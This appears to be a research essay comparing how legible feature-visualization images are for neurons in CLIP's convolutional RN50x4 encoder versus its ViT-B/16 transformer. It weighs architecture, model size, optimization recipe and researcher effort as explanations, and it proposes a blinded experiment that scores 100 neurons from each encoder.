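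A quick test without optimization would be to render several thousand English words as images, pass them through ViT-B/16, and list the words that most activate each expansion neuron. If the supposed music neuron responded most to words such as "album" and "concert", that would support its label much better than an image of a disco ball does. The share of neurons whose top words are all geographic could also be compared with the 2.5% for RN50x4.

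### What architecture could explain

The clearest architectural difference is that CLIP's ResNets apply a ReLU after the addition at the end of every block, as Bu and Gandelsman point out, while a transformer adds to its residual stream without a nonlinearity. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives individual channels a special role even in the running sum. Individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no such role. This could explain why the last layer of RN50x4 gives clear images while residual stream coordinates tend to give noise, at least in the classifiers that Ghiasi and colleagues tested.

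Expansion neurons resemble the channels of RN50x4 in that they come just after a nonlinearity and belong to a wide layer, so the comparison gives no reason to expect worse images from them. Because the legible images in both architectures come from layers with both properties, the comparison can't show which property matters.

Ghiasi and colleagues likened queries, keys and values, which they consider overcrowded, to the multimodal neurons that Goh and colleagues had studied. But Goh and colleagues obtained recognisable images for those neurons, which mostly respond to one subject in several forms that a researcher can show one at a time. The comparison doesn't help explain the noise, because such neurons differ from a coordinate that mixes hundreds of unrelated features.

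Architecture may also affect the optimization itself. For example, layers that skip positions leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Both kinds of encoder have such layers. The first convolution in CLIP's ResNets moves two pixels at a time, and the vision transformers cut the image into patches. Nobody appears to have compared how noisy the two encoders' gradients are.

Zhu and Cangelosi obtained more localized images from convolutional classifiers than from a transformer classifier. They attribute this to the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks, such as treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The difference they describe is one of degree, because the transformer's images for output units such as "ladybug" and "pineapple" still showed features of the right class.

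The position of the neurons also matters. The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 feeds directly into the attention pooling, which outputs the image embedding. The supposed death and music neurons are in layer 10 of 12 and affect the embedding mostly through later attention heads. Since CLIP compares the embedding with captions, neurons close to the embedding may represent more abstract subjects in either architecture.

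### What scale, recipe or effort could explain

Model size can't account for a difference between RN50x4 and the base transformers, because the image encoder of ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and that of RN50x4 has 87 million.

Size could matter within each family, but the evidence is mixed. Goh and colleagues had trouble with the largest networks, while zer0int's unscored gallery for ViT-L/14, which has 304 million parameters, includes captions that name objects. The gallery also comes from a method made for transformers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimized images tended to be less helpful for more accurate networks, but found no such trend for photographs. They compared seven convolutional networks, which differ in many ways besides accuracy.

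The recipes differ so much that this alone could explain any gap in image legibility. Goh and colleagues built on methods that earlier researchers had spent years refining on convolutional networks. Their article gives the faceted objective but not the full settings. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a small OpenAI code repository from 2021 that reproduces some of the diagrams, so an exact rerun may be possible. The transformer recipe relies on heavy noise, and nobody has reported whether RN50x4 needs it or whether it would improve images for RN50x64.

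Effort is harder to measure but probably matters. Goh's team of eight included Chris Olah, who had helped develop the standard method. They studied individual neurons closely, and one member labelled more than 1,500 images by hand. Ghiasi and colleagues spread their work over 38 transformers besides CLIP. If someone spent as long on ViT-B/16 as Goh's team spent on convolutional CLIP, they might find its neurons just as varied.

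### The missing comparison

Nobody has applied the same recipe to a convolutional CLIP encoder and a CLIP transformer and scored both sets of images. RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 would suit this comparison because they are nearly equal in size and OpenAI trained both on the same image-caption pairs with the same objective. But they differ in image resolution, and no layer of one corresponds exactly to a layer of the other.

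A researcher could draw 100 neurons at random from the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 and 100 from the expansion layer in the second-to-last block of ViT-B/16. The last block is unsuitable because its patch neurons don't affect the output. Each neuron would get one image from Goh and colleagues' recipe without facets and one from the transformer recipe. Generating the 400 images would take ten hours on one graphics card, at 90 seconds each. People would then use each image to pick out the photographs that most activate its neuron from among unrelated ones, without knowing which encoder or recipe the image came from.

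If the images for RN50x4 did better under both recipes, the architecture would be the likely cause. If each encoder did better with the recipe made for it, much of the apparent difference would come from tuning. With 100 neurons per group, a gap of 75% against 55% would be about three times the standard error, so the experiment could detect it. Adding RN50x64 would also test whether the transformer recipe works on the kind of model that Goh and colleagues found difficult.
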